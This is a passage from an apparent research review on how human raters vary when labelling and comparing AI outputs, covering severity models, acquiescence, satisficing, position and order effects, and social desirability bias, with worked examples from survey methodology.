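The argument assumes that a rater has the same aj for both responses, so if a rater is harsh only towards long responses, that harshness does not cancel out. People can also use scales in more complicated ways than a shift and a stretch, as Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*. If a developer derives preferences from separate scores, a lenient rater who gives both responses the top score produces a tie, even if one is clearly better.

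Still, general severity cannot explain why raters in datasets such as PreferRead and MultiPref so often prefer different responses. Those raters compared two responses to the same prompt, and judging both harshly gives a rater no reason to prefer one over the other.

### The same experts scoring and comparing

The best test of this argument would have the same people score and compare the same things. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with Chinese paintings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Five experts for each of three categories scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five criteria. After a two-day rest, they compared pairs of the same paintings, with ties allowed.

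The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this variation may come from differences between the paintings, since each group of experts judged its own category.

All five experts gave the same score in only 5.7% of cases. Zhao and colleagues then used each expert's scores to infer which painting in a pair that expert should prefer, and these inferred preferences were unanimous 28.7% of the time. When the experts compared the paintings directly, they agreed unanimously 42.4% of the time.

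The rise from 5.7% to 28.7% is consistent with severity cancelling out, although chance agreement is also more likely with three options than with five scores. The further rise to 42.4% must have other causes, because subtracting one of an expert's scores from another had already removed any constant severity. A five-point scale may turn small differences into ties. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that severity can drift during a session, in which case subtracting scores given at different times would not fully remove it. The experts also knew the paintings better by the time they compared them.

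Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) rose only from 0.306 for the derived preferences to 0.373 for the direct ones. The experts evidently differed in their tastes as well as in how they used the scale. They also spent about 108 hours on the comparisons, against 7 hours on the scores, because there were more than twelve times as many comparisons.

### Three raters and eight language models

*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) shows how much raters can differ in severity when they score language models. Eight models expressed the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences, using one to five emojis for each. Three fluent speakers each scored every result from 1 to 5, which gave 6,960 scores.

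The raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Sadab and Sakhawat divided the variance among its sources, treating the raters and sentences as random samples. The next table shows the four largest sources. The last two rows are approximate and follow from their other published statistics. The right-hand column applies the cancellation argument to a rater comparing two models' emojis for the same sentence.

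| Source of variance | Share | Would it cancel in a comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| Rater (general severity) | 29.1% | Yes |
| Sentence by rater (a rater scores all emojis for a sentence high or low) | 22.9% | Yes |
| Residual (everything else, including chance) | 32.6% | No |
| Sentence | 7.3% | Yes |
| Model by rater (a rater favours a model) | about 3.5% | No |
| Sentence by model (a model suits a sentence) | about 4.6% | No |

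The sentence and sentence-by-model effects are the same for all raters, so they do not make raters disagree. The other four sources do, and they make up about 88% of the variance. The rater and sentence-by-rater effects account for 52 of those 88 points. If the additive model holds, having raters compare emojis instead of scoring them would therefore remove nearly three fifths of the variance that separates their scores. Most of the rest is residual variance, which mixes momentary lapses with lasting tastes for particular combinations of emojis.

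Which model won also depended on which raters were included. Gemma-3-27B came first with the full panel and with the second rater removed. Without the first rater, Claude-3-Haiku won. Without the third, Mistral-Large won and Claude-3-Haiku came last.

Severity accounts for 29.1% of the variance, but it cannot have caused these changes, because each rater scored all eight models and a severe rater lowered every model's average equally. The winner changed because raters favoured different models. These preferences account for only about 3.5% of the variance, but the averages of the best and worst models were just 0.34 points apart, so small differences in taste were enough to reorder them. Raters differed in their taste for length and for emoji. Each additional emoji raised one rater's score by 0.33 points and another's by 0.09, and made no clear difference to the third's.

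When Sadab and Sakhawat used a conventional analysis, which treats the three raters as the only people of interest, 19 of the 28 differences between pairs of models were statistically significant. When they treated the raters as a sample of possible raters, none was.

They also calculated a generalizability coefficient, which estimates how reliably a panel of this size ranks the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The coefficient was 0.336, and reaching the usual standard of 0.8 would take 27 raters. Rating more sentences would hardly help, for the same reason that the design effect limits the value of more labels from the same people. By their formula, three raters would reach only about 0.35 even with an unlimited number of sentences.

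A panel of three raters supports the warning better than it supports the percentages. All three were university-educated and of similar age. If raters' averages follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the variance between raters, estimated from only three, runs from roughly a quarter of the estimate to about forty times it. The share of 29.1% may therefore be far off even for other Bangla speakers, and it is weak evidence about people who judge long answers in English. Other tasks can give much better results. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports a coefficient of 0.81 for just two human raters and two essay tasks. The coefficient is higher when the things being judged differ more, and the students' essays probably differed more than the eight models did.

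### Does correcting for severity change the ranking?

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the many-facet Rasch model to scores from OpenAI's early project on summarising text. Fifteen raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a simple rule that copied an article's first three sentences. Three raters were consistently lenient and three others mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

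In the raw averages, a model called T5 ranked first, a model trained on human-written summaries second, and a model trained with human feedback third. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that the raters who scored the top model in the corrected ranking had been severe and had avoided the ends of the scale.

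Severity may not have caused the whole change. A statistical model with no rater terms had already lifted the leading human-feedback model from third place to second. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of an article, so constant severity would have lowered all those scores alike. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also had to fit their rater model to each source separately, because they could not estimate a joint version. Separate fits need not share a zero point, which makes their averages hard to compare. They call the analysis a proof of concept.

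Correcting for severity also leaves a lot of disagreement. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to eight people's scores for 1,600 machine-written summaries. The model accounted for each rater's severity, but its predictions still typically missed the actual scores by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale.

When raters choose between two items, there is no general severity to correct, so researchers model how reliable each rater is. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025) assume that a rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula with some probability and otherwise chooses at random. They estimate that probability for each rater and give less weight to raters who seem to guess. On all their full datasets, the method picked the same winner as a Bradley-Terry model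 that treats raters alike.

The methods differed more when Aczel and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples of raters from the data. In HUMAINE, a collection of over 100,000 comparisons of language models, their method found the best model in 98.5% of samples, and the simpler method did so in 97.4%. The gap was far larger, 61% against 24%, for compressed images judged by people who had not passed a screening test. Modelling raters' reliability seems to matter most when some raters are careless. Two of the three researchers worked for a company that sells such evaluations and paid for the image data.

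These studies corrected scores or rankings, but none trained a reward model on the corrected data, so they do not show how much a correction would change the rewards.

### Error rates and the true label

Dawid and Skene proposed a different model of raters in 1979, and it remains a standard way of combining labels. It assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody observes, and that each rater has fixed error rates. For a harm flag, these are the share of harmful responses the rater misses and the share of harmless responses the rater flags.

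Suppose 20% of responses are harmful. Rater 1 flags 90% of the harmful responses and 20% of the harmless ones. Rater 2 is more reluctant and flags 60% and 2%. If only rater 1 flags a response, the probability that it is harmful is

(0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.98) = 0.31

If only rater 2 flags it, the probability is 0.48. A majority vote would tie in both cases, but the model gives more weight to a flag from a rater who rarely raises one.

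Since the true labels are unknown, the method estimates them together with the error rates. It can start from majority votes, measure each rater's errors against them, use those errors to update the probable labels, and repeat until the estimates stop changing much.

The Rasch model treats harmfulness as a matter of degree, so two careful raters with different cut-offs can disagree about a borderline response without either being wrong. The Dawid-Skene model treats one of them as mistaken and assumes that all harmful responses are equally easy to recognise. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) describes the hierarchical rater model, which combines the two approaches. In this model, a student's ability determines the true category of an answer, and raters differ both in severity and in how well they detect that category.

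The idea of a true label makes sense for questions of fact, such as whether a summary contradicts its article. It can also make sense for preferences if raters are supposed to apply someone else's standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that the InstructGPT researchers wanted labels that matched their own preferences. A label could then be wrong because the researchers would have chosen differently.

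If raters are supposed to give their own opinions, assuming that each comparison has one correct judgment does harm. Suppose seven of ten raters reliably prefer short answers and three reliably prefer long ones. The model of Dawid and Skene will treat the majority's taste as the truth and assign the other three very high error rates. With error rates that high, their votes for a long answer will even count as evidence that the short one is better. The method of Aczel and colleagues cannot reverse votes in this way, but it would treat the three as if they chose at random. The Rasch model would not represent them properly either, since it allows raters to differ in how high they score but assumes that they all share one underlying order from worst to best.

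## Agreeing, taking shortcuts and the order of options

A rater who flags many responses as harmful may have a strict standard, or may tend to say yes. Survey methodologists call this tendency to answer "yes", "true" or "agree" regardless of the question's content acquiescence. They also study respondents who save effort, for example by choosing the first acceptable option. Raters have at least as many chances to save effort as survey respondents do, but fewer chances to say yes, because most preference tasks ask which response is better.

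### How large acquiescence is

Researchers measure acquiescence by showing some respondents a statement and others its opposite. One group might see "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and the other "Pope Francis did not endorse Donald Trump". If beliefs alone decided the answers, as many people would call the first statement true as would call the second one false. A tendency to say yes raises the first share and lowers the second:

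share accepting the claim = b + a

share rejecting its opposite = b − a

Here b is the share who believe the claim and a is the effect of acquiescence. The average of the two results is b, and half their difference is a. In one survey, 64% accepted the claim that the FBI director had told Congress in October 2016 about new emails on Hillary Clinton's server, but only 22% rejected the opposite claim. By this formula, an estimated 43% believed the claim, and acquiescence raised the first result by 21 points and lowered the second by the same amount. The formula is valid only if acquiescence is equally strong for both wordings, which nobody can check from these two numbers.

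The example comes from experiments that *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* re-examines. The experiments tested 53 questions on people in the United States and China, and for all but one, measured belief was higher with the original wording than with the reversed wording. Paying for correct answers did not solve the problem. The error matters most for rare beliefs. If 2% of people believe a conspiracy theory and another 10% agree with it out of habit, a survey will report that 12% believe it, six times the true figure.

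The effect also depends on which panel supplies the respondents. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* repeated the experiment in August 2025 on two online panels. On the platform used for the original U.S. survey, the two wordings differed by about 12 percentage points on average, close to the original 15. On a panel with better quality control, they differed by about 5. On the first platform, people who claimed a postgraduate degree showed the most acquiescence, which contradicts decades of research linking acquiescence to less education. This pattern was absent from the better panel, and the paper attributes it to inattentive and fraudulent respondents.

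### Why people agree

Some researchers think respondents acquiesce because they see the researcher as an authority and defer to them. Acquiescence is considerably higher in countries with strong norms of deference, which fits this account. Others consider acquiescence a personality trait, in which case the same people should say yes on every topic.

A third explanation is that agreeing takes less effort than thinking. The difference between the two panels supports this, since the effect was larger among inattentive people. However, payments did not remove acquiescence, which suggests that laziness is not the whole cause. Many people may have no firm belief to report, however hard they try. Graham (2023), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, found that even respondents who said they were 100% certain of a falsehood often changed their answers over time.

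If acquiescence is a trait, some raters will say yes more often throughout a project. If it is a way of saving effort, it will depend on the pay and the length of the task, which the developer can change.

### Where raters can say yes

A rater choosing between response A and response B has no statement to agree with, so acquiescence, like severity, cannot explain why raters prefer different responses. It can affect yes/no flags ("Is this response harmful?") and ratings of statements such as "This response is helpful". Raters' preference for responses that agree with the user is a different bias, because it depends on what the response says rather than on the rater's tendency to answer "yes" or "agree".

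Asking a second question with the opposite meaning would distinguish raters with a strict standard from those prone to acquiescence, the tendency to say yes whatever the question. A strict rater who says yes when asked whether a response is harmful will say no when asked whether it is safe, while an acquiescent rater will say yes to both. It would be better to ask the second question about other responses or at another time, because raters who see both questions together will notice the contradiction.

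In one experiment, a lasting habit of saying yes could have had only a small effect on the labels. Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, had 1,007 people label 20 tweets each as hate speech, offensive language or neither, in most versions by answering yes/no questions. Differences between raters explained 3% of the variability in the labels. Some of that 3% could come from raters applying stricter standards than others, so the tendency to say yes would account for even less.

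Raters can also agree with a suggested label, as some projects show one proposed by a program and ask whether it is correct. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) showed raters suggestions described as AI-generated. Raters were less likely to correct a suggestion when they had to supply the right value to report an error. This suggests they were avoiding effort, because a wish to agree should not depend on how much typing a correction takes. Raters who said they were sceptical of AI judged the suggestions more accurately.

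### Satisficing

The social psychologist Jon Krosnick set out the standard theory of satisficing in 1991. People satisfice, or take shortcuts, more when a question is difficult and when they are less able or less motivated to work out the answer. In the mild form, a respondent goes through all the steps of answering, but superficially. In the strong form, the respondent picks an answer that looks reasonable without searching their memory or weighing evidence.

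All three conditions apply to raters. Comparing two long answers about tax law is difficult, especially for a rater who knows nothing about tax. Raters differ most from survey respondents in their motivation. A respondent who loses interest can usually stop without losing much, whereas a rater who is paid per item earns more per hour by working faster. A fixed hourly wage removes this incentive, but a bored rater may still stop reading carefully.

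Survey methodologists treat straight-lining, or choosing the option in the same position for every question, as one of several signs of satisficing. A straight-liner's survey answers may look like a consistent opinion, but a rater who always chooses the left response produces random labels if the software shuffles the sides. Suppose careful raters agree with one another 70% of the time and one rater in ten always chooses the left response. Any pair that includes such a rater agrees half the time, so overall agreement falls to about 66%. The developer can find these raters by counting how often each one chose the left side.

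In surveys, a high rate of "don't know" answers is another sign of taking shortcuts, but it transfers poorly to rating work. Half of the raters in the tweet experiment had a "don't know" option. Eckman and colleagues report that fewer than 3% used it and that it did not change the overall distribution of labels. Raters may worry that a client will reject work with many unanswered items. In another project, raters could mark a label as uncertain. They did so more often for some kinds of text, and the trained model also had trouble with those kinds, so the uncertainty marks were useful information about the text.

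Answering too quickly and choosing early options are the other common signs of taking shortcuts. Eye-tracking studies show that survey respondents often don't read every option when a question lets them tick several. Researchers have to observe raters at work to find out whether they read both responses.

### What raters read before choosing

De Langis and colleagues tracked how raters read by blurring the text on the screen and recording the path of the mouse, which raters had to move over the words to read them. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, and each person received $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs.

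Raters often did not finish reading the responses. They skipped about 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, and the skipped words were concentrated near the end. De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters recognise the weaker response early and stop reading it. This is satisficing, and it may do little harm when one response is plainly worse, but it does harm when the end of a response contains a serious mistake or the only correct answer.

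Raters who disagreed read about as much of the text as raters who agreed, at 57% of the words against 58%. (Nobody reaches 100%, because readers barely pause on words such as "the".) Raters who disagreed read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315, and were more likely to go back and forth between the responses. Raters who agreed, however, were more likely to go back to a section at all. The slow reading and repeated switching suggest that disagreement arose more from close comparisons than from carelessness.

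The evidence is limited because people may read differently when they have to uncover the text with a mouse. De Langis and colleagues also excluded the 1.9% of trials in which someone read less than a tenth of the words, which were probably some of the most careless judgments in the study.

### Position bias and disagreement

If raters read the first response fully and skim the second, they may favour the first. De Langis and colleagues found no such bias in their study. This is fairly informative, because with about 2,900 judgments even a 52% share for one position would have been statistically significant if the judgments were independent. But the test only measures the average across raters. If some raters favoured the left response and just as many favoured the right, their habits would cancel out, and ten judgments per person are too few to reveal them.

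A position bias that all raters share could be considerable without causing much disagreement. Suppose response A has a score 0.5 higher than response B, and each rater gives whichever response comes first a bonus of 0.4. This bonus would make the first of two equally good responses win 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability of choosing A:

- A comes first: 1 / (1 + exp(−0.9)) = 0.711
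- B comes first: 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1)) = 0.525

If two otherwise identical raters see the responses in opposite orders, the probability that one chooses A and the other B is 0.711 × 0.475 + 0.289 × 0.525, or 49%. Without the bonus, each would choose A with probability 0.622, and they would disagree 47% of the time. The bias adds only two percentage points because the responses were close enough for raters to disagree almost half the time anyway.

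The general rule is simple. If one rater chooses A with probability p + d and the other with probability p − d, they disagree with probability

2p(1 − p) + 2d²

In the example p is 0.618 and d is 0.093, so the second term is 0.017. Because d is squared, a difference between raters adds very little unless it is large. The table extends the example to stronger biases.

| Bonus for the first response | Chance of choosing A if first / if second | Disagreement if both see A first | Disagreement if they see opposite orders | Disagreement if the order is random for each rater |
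|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 0.4 | 0.71 / 0.52 | 41% | 49% | 47% |
| 1 | 0.82 / 0.38 | 30% | 58% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.92 / 0.18 | 14% | 77% | 49% |

The last column describes a project that shuffles the order separately for each rater. Half of the pairs of raters then see the same order, and their extra agreement offsets the extra disagreement among the other pairs. Even a bonus of 2, which would make raters choose the first of two equal responses 88% of the time, raises disagreement by only two points. A developer therefore can't conclude from a normal rate of agreement that position doesn't matter.

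### The order of items and questions

Items can also influence the judgments that follow them. In the tweet experiment, raters who had first seen less hateful tweets called the middling ones hate speech 51% of the time, compared with 33% for raters who had first seen more hateful tweets. Survey methodologists call this a contrast effect. The evidence is preliminary. The difference is large, but by the formula it would add only 1.6 percentage points to the disagreement between two raters, one from each group, if all middling tweets were equally likely to receive the label.

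Raters' labelling may also change as they work. Beck describes a 2024 study in which raters became slightly less likely to flag a tweet as hateful or offensive the more tweets they had already labelled. Eckman and colleagues note that the study's design could not identify the cause, which might be fatigue, growing experience or getting used to offensive language.

Questions asked before a rating can also affect it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of raters to check responses for a list of errors before giving an overall score, and another group to give only the score. The first group's scores were more closely related to the errors. Adding a checklist to a preference task may therefore change the preferences collected.

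### One screen or two

Some survey respondents learn that "yes" leads to further questions and begin to answer "no" to avoid them. *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), the full paper on the tweet experiment, compared three question formats that differed in which answer, if any, led to another question. One group chose a category on a single screen. A second group first answered whether the tweet contained hate speech and saw the question about offensive language only after a "no". A third first answered whether the tweet was offensive and saw the question about hate speech only after a "yes".

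The first group labelled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive. In the second group, where "yes" ended the task for that tweet, hate speech rose to 46.6% and offensive language fell to 35.4%. In the third group, where "no" ended it, the shares were 39.3% and 33.8%. The two categories together made up 81% of tweets in the first group, 82% in the second and 73% in the third. In both the second and third groups, the labels shifted toward the answer that saved the rater a question. The third group's total may also have dropped because a rater who found a tweet hateful but not offensive had no way to record that.

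Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, removed this incentive by asking everyone about both categories, regardless of their earlier answers. They randomly assigned 917 people to five designs and collected labels from three people per design for each of 3,000 tweets. All raters earned a fixed hourly wage.

| Design | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
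| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest flags of both kinds. Survey methodologists have likewise found that people select fewer options from a tick-box list than when they answer yes or no to each one. They attribute this to satisficing, in which people tick one or two boxes and move on, whereas separate yes/no questions make them consider each option. But yes/no questions also let people say yes out of habit. Either explanation could account for the extra flags on separate screens, and there are no correct answers to check the flags against to see which is right.

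Kern and colleagues also trained BERT models, an older type of language model, on the labels from each design. The results give some support to the first explanation. Models trained on the single-screen labels were the worst at predicting whether a rater would call a tweet offensive, with a balanced accuracy of 0.772 against 0.792 to 0.802 for the others. Models generally did no better on test labels from their own design than on labels from other designs. If the single screen had merely lowered the number of flags, its models should have done better on single-screen test labels, so less careful labels are a better explanation. For hate speech, though, the single-screen models were about average, and single-screen test labels were the easiest to predict.

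In the last two designs, raters flagged each category more often when it came in the first batch than in the second, and Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue is the cause.

An ordinary project uses one design for all raters, so none of these differences would appear as disagreement. Even if half of the raters had used one screen and half had used two screens, a seven-point difference in the average flagging rate would add less than one point of disagreement, unless the shifts on particular tweets were much larger than the average.

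### Confident wrong answers

Raters who want to save effort can judge a response by features that are easy to see, such as a confident tone, instead of checking its facts, which takes longer. Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects judgments of accuracy. They had language models answer the same kinds of requests under instructions that the crowdworkers couldn't see, which told the models to be cautious and uncertain, or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked whether each response contained factual errors, and the three researchers carefully checked a smaller sample. The table leaves out responses that refused the request.

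| Style of response | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, which contained the most. Their error figure for cautious responses is more than half the researchers' figure, but for assertive responses it is less than a tenth.

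The exact ratios are uncertain. The researchers checked 300 responses for each type of error, or about 60 per style if divided evenly, so the 24.6% figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. They also knew what they were testing, and acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. The crowd's figures come from a vote among several raters, which discards errors that only a minority noticed. If each of four raters independently spotted 30% of the errors, the vote would record only about 22%. None of this explains why the crowd found fewer errors as the tone became more confident.

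Acquiescence cannot explain it either, because a yes meant reporting an error, and the crowdworkers said yes too rarely. Lack of time is a more plausible explanation. They were instructed to look facts up online, but they earned £0.60 for checking two responses for all the types of error. Their median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on both responses.

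If a confident tone misleads most raters in the same way, it makes them agree on the wrong response. In an earlier round of the study, Hosking and colleagues measured agreement using Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance. It was 0.64 for factual errors, which they consider good. Raters can easily agree in this way when most of them overlook most errors.

More assertive responses also tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but this may be because good responses also sound more confident. Scores rose with length too, until responses became repetitive, but longer responses may have been more informative. Only an experiment that changes the tone or length without changing the content can separate these possibilities. The secret instructions came close to doing this for tone, but they also changed the number of errors in the responses.

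Hosking and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. But the models differed in other ways, so RLHF may not be the cause.

### Reducing shortcuts

Randomising the order is the easiest remedy for position bias. In the example with a bonus of 0.4, a project that always showed A first would estimate the gap between the responses as 0.9 instead of the true 0.5. With random order, the estimate would be 0.48. The remaining bias makes the gap look slightly smaller but no longer favours one response. If the project records which response came first, the developer can also include the bonus in the model and estimate it.

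Shuffling the items also prevents a few extreme ones from influencing all raters in the same way. But it conflicts with active learning, in which a program chooses the next item for people to label. Random order doesn't reduce the influence of tone or length, because these stay the same wherever a response appears.

Many survey organisations keep process data, such as mouse movements and the time spent on each screen. Eckman and colleagues suggest that labelling projects do the same and prompt people who click through too fast. In surveys, such prompts slowed respondents down and did not make them quit. Process data can raise privacy concerns, and they need careful interpretation. Someone who never scrolled to the second response has not compared the two, but a moderately fast rater may have had easy pairs. In the mouse-tracking study, the raters who disagreed were the slower ones.

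Developers also insert test items with known answers. Hosking and colleagues paired some responses with an answer to a different prompt, and raters gave the misplaced answer the lower score more than 97% of the time. Yet similar crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors. On the weaker of the two survey panels, self-reported postgraduates still acquiesced the most when the analysis included only people who had passed every attention check. Easy tests catch people who are not reading at all. To catch raters who trust a confident tone, a developer would need test pairs in which the confident response is wrong and the hesitant one is right. De Langis and colleagues propose asking questions about the last part of a response, which would catch raters who stop reading halfway.

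## Social desirability in surveys and in paid rating

Some survey respondents know the true answer to a question but give a different one because the truth would make them look bad. They say they voted when they didn't, or deny taking drugs. Survey methodologists call this social desirability bias. Paid raters may also have a reason to give answers that make them look good, because they work for someone who can see their labels and stop giving them work. Other pressures seem weaker for raters than for survey respondents, since raters judge a text rather than their own lives and no interviewer sits opposite them.

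### Impressing others and deceiving oneself

Krumpal (2011) describes two components of the bias in *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys*. In impression management, respondents choose the answer they expect others to approve of. In self-deception, they protect their good opinion of themselves, and would give the same answer even if nobody else could read it. For example, a man who knows he smokes fifteen cigarettes a day but tells his doctor five is managing an impression. He is deceiving himself if he counts only the cigarettes he buys and believes that total.

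*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) adds the fear of material harm, such as a fine or the loss of a job. These motives can distort answers to the same question in opposite directions. *Response Effects in Surveys* (Sudman and Bradburn, 1974) gives the example of income, where a respondent may leave out racetrack winnings in case the family hears of them, or inflate the total to impress the interviewer.

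Survey answers depend a lot on who else is present. In studies that Krumpal reviews, adolescents reported less drug use when they answered at home than at school. They may play it down around their parents and exaggerate it around their classmates.

### Checking answers against records

Researchers can sometimes check each answer against a tax file, a medical test or an electoral register. If people misreport to look good, most errors will favour the respectable answer. In a study of Ugandan businesses that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, 85% of tax evaders denied evading tax, while few honest taxpayers said they had evaded it. Answers about completed degrees were much more accurate.

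Tourangeau and Yan's 2007 review, *Sensitive questions in surveys*, concluded that misreporting on sensitive topics is quite common and depends largely on the situation. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, cite the review's finding that between 30% and 70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreported their use.

Comparisons with national totals are less reliable. In the U.S. election study of 1952, 74% of respondents said they had voted, but official turnout was 63%. Some respondents may have lied or misremembered, but voters may also have been more willing than nonvoters to take part in the survey.

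### Taking the interviewer away

If respondents want to impress the interviewer, they should answer more honestly when there isn't one. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a 2019 Norwegian experiment that randomly assigned people to a telephone or web survey about voting. Overreporting of voting was 4.2% by telephone and 2.8% on the web. Underreporting was 0.3% in both, so the interviewer affected only the error that made respondents look better.

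Krumpal reports that Tourangeau and Yan combined nine surveys and found that having parents in the room made answers clearly more socially desirable, while having a spouse there had no significant effect.

Switching a questionnaire from paper to computer seems to have little effect on socially desirable responding. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, a set of three meta-analyses, found a difference of 0.01 between the two, which is practically zero. Most of the data came from questionnaires about personality and mental health, so the result may not hold for questions about crime or drugs. Raters already work alone at a screen, which removes pressure from an interviewer but not from an employer.

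### How a list experiment works

A list experiment estimates how many people have done something without asking anyone to admit it. Respondents hear a list of statements and say only how many apply to them. A random half hears the same list with a sensitive statement added. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies.

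Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey on vote buying in Kenya's 2007 election. The control list had four harmless statements, such as having read the newspaper almost every day to follow the campaign. Of the 622 people in the control group, 290 counted one statement, 235 two, 72 three and 25 four. Their average is

(290 × 1 + 235 × 2 + 72 × 3 + 25 × 4) / 622 = 1.73

A second group heard the additional statement "You received money from a party or politician", and its average was 1.93. The difference of 0.20 means that about 20% had received money. A third group instead heard a statement about having voted for a party or politician because of such money. Its average was 1.96, which implies that 23% had done so.

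When asked directly, a similar share of Kenyan respondents said they had received money, but a clearly smaller share said it had influenced them. They seem to have been willing to admit taking the money, but not being swayed by it.

The estimates are imprecise. The true second figure cannot be higher than the first, because nobody can be swayed by money they never received. Based on the published counts, each estimate has a margin of error of about ten points either way, which easily explains the discrepancy. Blair and colleagues calculate that a typical list experiment would need 28,000 respondents to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. With 1,000 respondents, the list gives the better estimate only if the direct question's bias exceeds 5.6 points, according to a correction in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*.

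List experiments can also introduce errors. Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two studies that checked list experiments against individual records, and in both the direct question was more accurate. In the Ugandan study, false admissions made up about 18% of all admissions with the list and 5% with the direct question, apparently because the task confused people. In a study of voter turnout, some respondents seem to have named a plausible number without counting. A list also cannot correct for self-deception, because respondents still know which statements they counted.

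### How large the bias is

Blair and colleagues collected 264 list experiments on topics where researchers had expected bias, and subtracted each list estimate from the estimate from direct questioning. A negative number in the table means people admitted less when asked directly.

| Topic | Expected error | Average difference in points (95% interval) | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buying | Underreporting | −8 (−13 to −4) | 19 |
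| Voter turnout | Overreporting | +7 (−1 to +14) | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Underreporting | +4 (−2 to +9) | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Underreporting | −1 (−7 to +4) | 12 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Underreporting | −1 (−8 to +6) | 16 |
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overreporting | +14 (+7 to +21) | 21 |

Across all topics, the average bias was −4 points where researchers expected underreporting and +12 where they expected overreporting. Blair and colleagues were surprised to find almost no bias in reports of prejudice. People may state their prejudices openly, or the list may not hide their answers well enough for them to admit more.

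Another indirect method gives larger effects. Respondents toss a coin in private to determine whether they answer the question truthfully or just say yes. A 2005 meta-analysis cited by Bursztyn and colleagues found that such methods raised admissions of stigmatised behaviour by 11 points on average. Some of that increase may again come from confusion, and the method performed poorly in many of the studies where answers could be checked against records.

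The largest average in the table concerns authoritarian regimes, which can punish people for the wrong answer. The topics differ in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that the audience's power over the respondent matters more than how embarrassing the subject is. If so, an employer could influence raters even when the subject isn't embarrassing.

### Whether rating meets the conditions

According to Blair and colleagues, the bias occurs only if a respondent

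1. has some person or organisation in mind while answering (possibly themselves),
2. believes that this audience can find out or infer the answer,
3. believes that the audience prefers a particular answer, and
4. expects a cost for not giving it.

Krumpal describes a similar theory in which the conditions multiply, so that the bias disappears if any one of them is absent.

Paid rating easily meets the first two conditions. The employer is an audience, and if the project stores each label under the rater's account, the employer can look up who gave it. An anonymous web survey offers more privacy. Even account numbers that look anonymous may identify raters. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a 2013 study showing that worker IDs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, could reveal who the workers were.

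The fourth condition is often met too. Some projects remove raters who disagree too often with the others, and a rater who depends on the income has more to lose than a survey respondent who risks only embarrassment.

The third condition is the weakest. If two responses explain equally well how to sort a list in Python, a rater has no idea which one the employer would like. The employer's preference is easier to guess when the responses concern harm or politics. A rater may assume that an AI company wants cautious answers, and therefore rate a refusal above a frank answer about drugs. Ratings of these items can also reveal something about the rater, since calling a racist joke harmless may look like approval. The bias should therefore be concentrated in a minority of items, unless a project consists mainly of such material.

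What the employer wants may differ from what society approves of. Bursztyn and colleagues use the term "experimenter demand effect" for respondents adapting their answers to what they think the researcher expects. The equivalent for raters is an employer demand effect. If raters believe that the company wants its chatbot to be daring, this effect will raise their ratings of a racist joke, while ordinary social desirability will lower them.

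Adapting to the employer is a bias only if the project wants the raters' own opinions. A rater who correctly guessed what the InstructGPT researchers preferred was doing the job well. But if a developer asks raters what they themselves find offensive and they report what they think the developer finds offensive, their answers are biased.

Eckman and colleagues note that raters sometimes rely too heavily on the examples in their instructions. Raters may do this because they want to please, or because they have no better guide to an unfamiliar task.

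### Whether it makes raters agree or disagree

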